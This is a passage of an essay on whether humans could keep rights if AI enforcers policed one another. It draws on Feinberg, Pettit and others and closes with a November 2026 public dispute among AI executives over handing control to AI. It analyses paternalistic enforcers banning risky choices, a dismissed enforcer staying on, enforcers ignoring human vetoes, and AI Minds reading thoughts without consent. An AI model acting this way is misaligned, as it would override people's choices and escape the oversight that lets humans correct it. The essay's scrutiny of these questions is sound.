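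*The Nature and Value of Rights* (Feinberg, 1970) imagines Nowheresville, a world like ours but with plenty of kindness and hardly any rights. Its people give to charity, obey the law and reward good service, but nobody can demand anything as their due. A servant is grateful for a reward and does not think to complain if none comes. In the real world, a lender can insist on repayment, protest if it does not come, or forgive the debt. Feinberg thought Nowheresville most conspicuously lacked this activity of claiming.

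He then added contracts and property to Nowheresville, but every obligation was owed to a ruler or to God. Someone who broke a contract would wrong the ruler, not the other party. Small children often think this way. A boy who has kicked his brother may gladly apologize to their father but resent apologizing to his brother.

AI enforcers could protect humans perfectly and still leave them without rights, as in Feinberg's Nowheresville. If the enforcers thought they owed their duty to one another or to their developers, a system that starved a town would have to answer to the enforcers, and the town would have no say. Feinberg's life insurance example suggests a remedy. When a man insures his life and names his wife as beneficiary, she has a right to the money even though the company made its promise to him. A treaty among AI systems could likewise name every human as a beneficiary, so that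 each could claim protection on their own behalf.

Such a treaty would meet Feinberg's standard more easily than Pettit's. A prisoner in a lawless camp has a right not to be tortured, although nobody will enforce it. Humans could likewise have valid claims against enforcers they cannot control, and the enforcers could sincerely recognize those claims, but humans would still depend on the enforcers' goodwill, as a slave depends on a kindly master's.

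### Children and the citizens of weak states

People often hold rights that only others can enforce. The legal philosopher Neil MacCormick used children as a test case in a 1976 essay that Nino (1992) reprinted in *Rights*. He argued that a baby has a right to care, although it can neither demand that care nor release anyone from providing it. Kuwaitis still had a right to their country after Iraq invaded in 1990, even though they needed foreign armies to get it back.

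These examples show that humans would not lose their rights merely because AI systems enforced them. But a child's protectors have to answer to other people. A social worker who ignores a beaten child may lose their job, and voters, though each is far weaker than the state, can punish a government that neglects children. Children also grow up and can then vote or sue. The governments that freed Kuwait had voters, courts and allies to consider. AI enforcers would answer at most to one another, and the humans they protected would never become their equals.

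Even with this accountability, children are not free in Pettit's sense. Luck cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents inevitably dominate their children, because removing that power would also destroy the intimacy and care children need. Gheaus wants parents to dominate as little as they can. Enforcers could adopt the same aim. But children need guardians because their judgement is immature, and it would be insulting to give adults that reason for having enforcers.

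Some critics of Pettit think no society can meet his standard. In any democracy, a large enough group of citizens could band together and dominate the rest, so everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's restraint. If so, depending on AI enforcers differs from ordinary citizenship only in degree. That difference still matters, because a citizen threatened by one group can offer another group a vote, money or labour in return for help, while humans who had lost all their power would have nothing to offer.

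### An enforcer that protects people too much

An enforcer that reads the floor broadly could forbid anything dangerous. Suppose a million people climb mountains each year and one in ten thousand dies. An enforcer that treated every avoidable death as a breach would close the mountains and save a hundred lives a year. It might also ban alcohol, motorcycles and risky surgery. It could even silence preachers and politicians it thought too persuasive, in the name of preventing manipulation.

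Luck explains that Pettit counts paternalism as domination because the person who interferes acts on their own view of your interests and dismisses yours. This is true even if the enforcer is right about the risks. Over-protection also fails Feinberg's test, since the holder of a right can normally choose whether to insist on it. If an enforcer carries a climber off a mountain, she doesn't get that choice, and her protection becomes a rule she must obey.

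Enforcers could avoid most of this by acting only when one party harms another and leaving people free to endanger themselves. Manipulation is harder to handle. If someone agrees to let a digital mind rewrite their motives, the enforcer has to judge whether the agreement was free, and it could dismiss any decision it disliked as manipulated. Delaying such decisions might be better than forbidding them. A month's wait, without contact with the persuader, would give people time to reconsider and leave the final choice to them.

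### Enforcers that disagree

Enforcers that all endorse the floor could still interpret it differently. Suppose a company offers brain implants that make people permanently content, and ten thousand people accept. One enforcer sees a free choice and another sees overwhelming manipulation. If both act on their own interpretation, one will try to shut the company down while the other defends it, and people could die in the fight between their protectors. Violators would also seek out whichever enforcer interpreted the rules most leniently.

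Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI could settle factual disagreements that now block treaties, but they also think better information might make politics more about conflicts of value. The two enforcers might agree completely on what the implant does to a brain and still disagree on whether it takes away liberty. Greater intelligence may not resolve that disagreement, and the people whose liberty is at stake have a strong claim to decide the question.

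Enforcers could also require more agreement for some actions than for others. Suppose three enforcers each wrongly see a breach in 10% of innocent cases, independently of one another. If any one of them can pause an AI system, they will wrongly pause about 27% of innocent activities, which may be tolerable because a pause is easy to reverse. If all three must agree before overriding a person's choice, they will wrongly override it in only 0.1% of innocent cases. But if half of each enforcer's mistakes came from a flaw they all shared, that figure would rise to about 5%.

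### What could give humans standing

Dean Ball leads a team at OpenAI that studies how free societies should adapt to AI. He opened the team's blog with *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which quotes James Madison's question about whether people could trust "parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power". The same doubt applies to any right that humans might write down for themselves before they lose the power to enforce it.

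Written rules sometimes restrain people who could ignore them. The United States Supreme Court commands no soldiers, but presidents usually obey it, partly out of principle and partly because they would lose support if they defied it. AI enforcers would need similar reasons to respect human decisions.

**A right to complain** would be the easiest to keep. People know when they are hungry or frightened, and an enforcer that endorsed the floor would want to hear about it even if nobody could make it listen. Complaints would do more good if people could take them to a different enforcer, and if that enforcer had to publish its reasons. The League of Nations allowed minorities to petition it but never heard them in person, and few of their petitions reached its Council.

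Feinberg thought that being able to make claims was essential to self-respect. In Pomona College's *Feinberg on Rights*, a set of class notes, a teacher and two students object that people can also stand up for themselves by criticizing those who mistreat them. In further Pomona notes, the teacher adds that neither claiming nor criticizing will by itself keep rubbish out of your yard. Both depend on somebody responding. People also have to understand what has gone wrong before they can complain about it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A starving person could still complain of hunger, but might not be able to identify the change in financial rules that caused it.

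**A say in appointing enforcers** is most valuable at the start, when humans can still refuse to switch one on. Later, a dismissed enforcer might stay anyway. Suppose five enforcers are equally strong and humans vote to dismiss one. The other four can easily remove it if they all respect the vote, but the dismissal fails if two of them side with it. The vote can't force any enforcer to act, but loyal enforcers can use it as a signal to act together when they might otherwise struggle to agree on the timing.

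Who may vote would be controversial. Digital minds could fairly object to a human-only electorate, since the enforcers would inspect their hardware too. But if every digital mind had a vote and copying were unrestricted, whoever made the most copies could choose the enforcers. Bostrom and Shulman point out that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either regulate their production or give up one person, one vote.

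If each person could veto AI enforcers' protection from risks they had chosen, a climber could stay on a dangerous mountain. If people could also veto changes to the human rights floor, enforcers couldn't gradually redefine it. A majority veto over rescues would be dangerous, because the majority could use it to abandon a minority it hated, and a violator could threaten voters until they called the enforcers off. Humans are also too slow to veto a response to an attack that lasts seconds, so they could only review it afterwards.

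Humans could not physically enforce a veto against an AI enforcer they were unable to overpower. Sparrow considers whether an AI could be designed so that it could never want to act against people, but doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also points out that such an AI might be stuck with a mistaken idea of people's interests. A veto would therefore work only as long as the enforcers chose to obey it or made one another obey it.

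Several independent enforcers could supply the force that humans lacked. If one ignored a complaint, dismissal or veto, the others could make it comply. That would be safer than relying on a single dominant enforcer, and Pettit accepts that domination comes in degrees. However, the enforcers as a group would still answer to nobody else. A reader of the blog thezvi notes that the same is true in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, where vast AIs called Minds look after humans in great comfort. When one Mind reads people's thoughts without their consent, the only penalty is that the other Minds give it an insulting nickname. The Minds are independent and mostly kind, but they do not regard the victim's complaint as a reason to use force.

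### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly over whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive speaking for himself, had raised the subject in an October lecture at Harvard, which he adapted into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). The title refers to a widespread belief in the industry that AI will inevitably take over running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he "despises" this belief and thinks its adherents have overestimated how quickly AI would displace people. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, and that much of liberalism might not survive if autonomous AI companies began to beat human ones.

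Other executives defended human control. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" and said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch".

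On 25 November, Mills (2026) described a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should give superintelligent AI some decision-making power. The Axios report, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, was based on unnamed sources. Some employees reportedly agreed that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. Supporters argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare this with letting self-driving cars replace human drivers once the cars are safer. Mills also cited a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that society would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse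 decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and may need limits on how autonomously it builds its successors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes his complaint that some rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight,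 and Axios stood by its report.

Wang, Altman, Ball and Amodei all publicly oppose government by AI. They disagree more about where to limit automation and whether their rivals are sincere. Their companies compete for the same customers, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do if giving up control became profitable.

Amodei distinguishes tasks from governance, and mutual policing involves both. Searching a computer for evidence of a breach is a task, but deciding what liberty requires and using force against those who violate it is governing. The comparison with self-driving cars works only for the task, because a passenger who dislikes a car can get out, while someone who disliked an enforcer's idea of liberty could not escape it unless other enforcers took their side. Deliberately giving enforcers this authority would be the kind of handover all four men reject, but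 their statements in the dispute do not explain who would protect people if humans lost control anyway.
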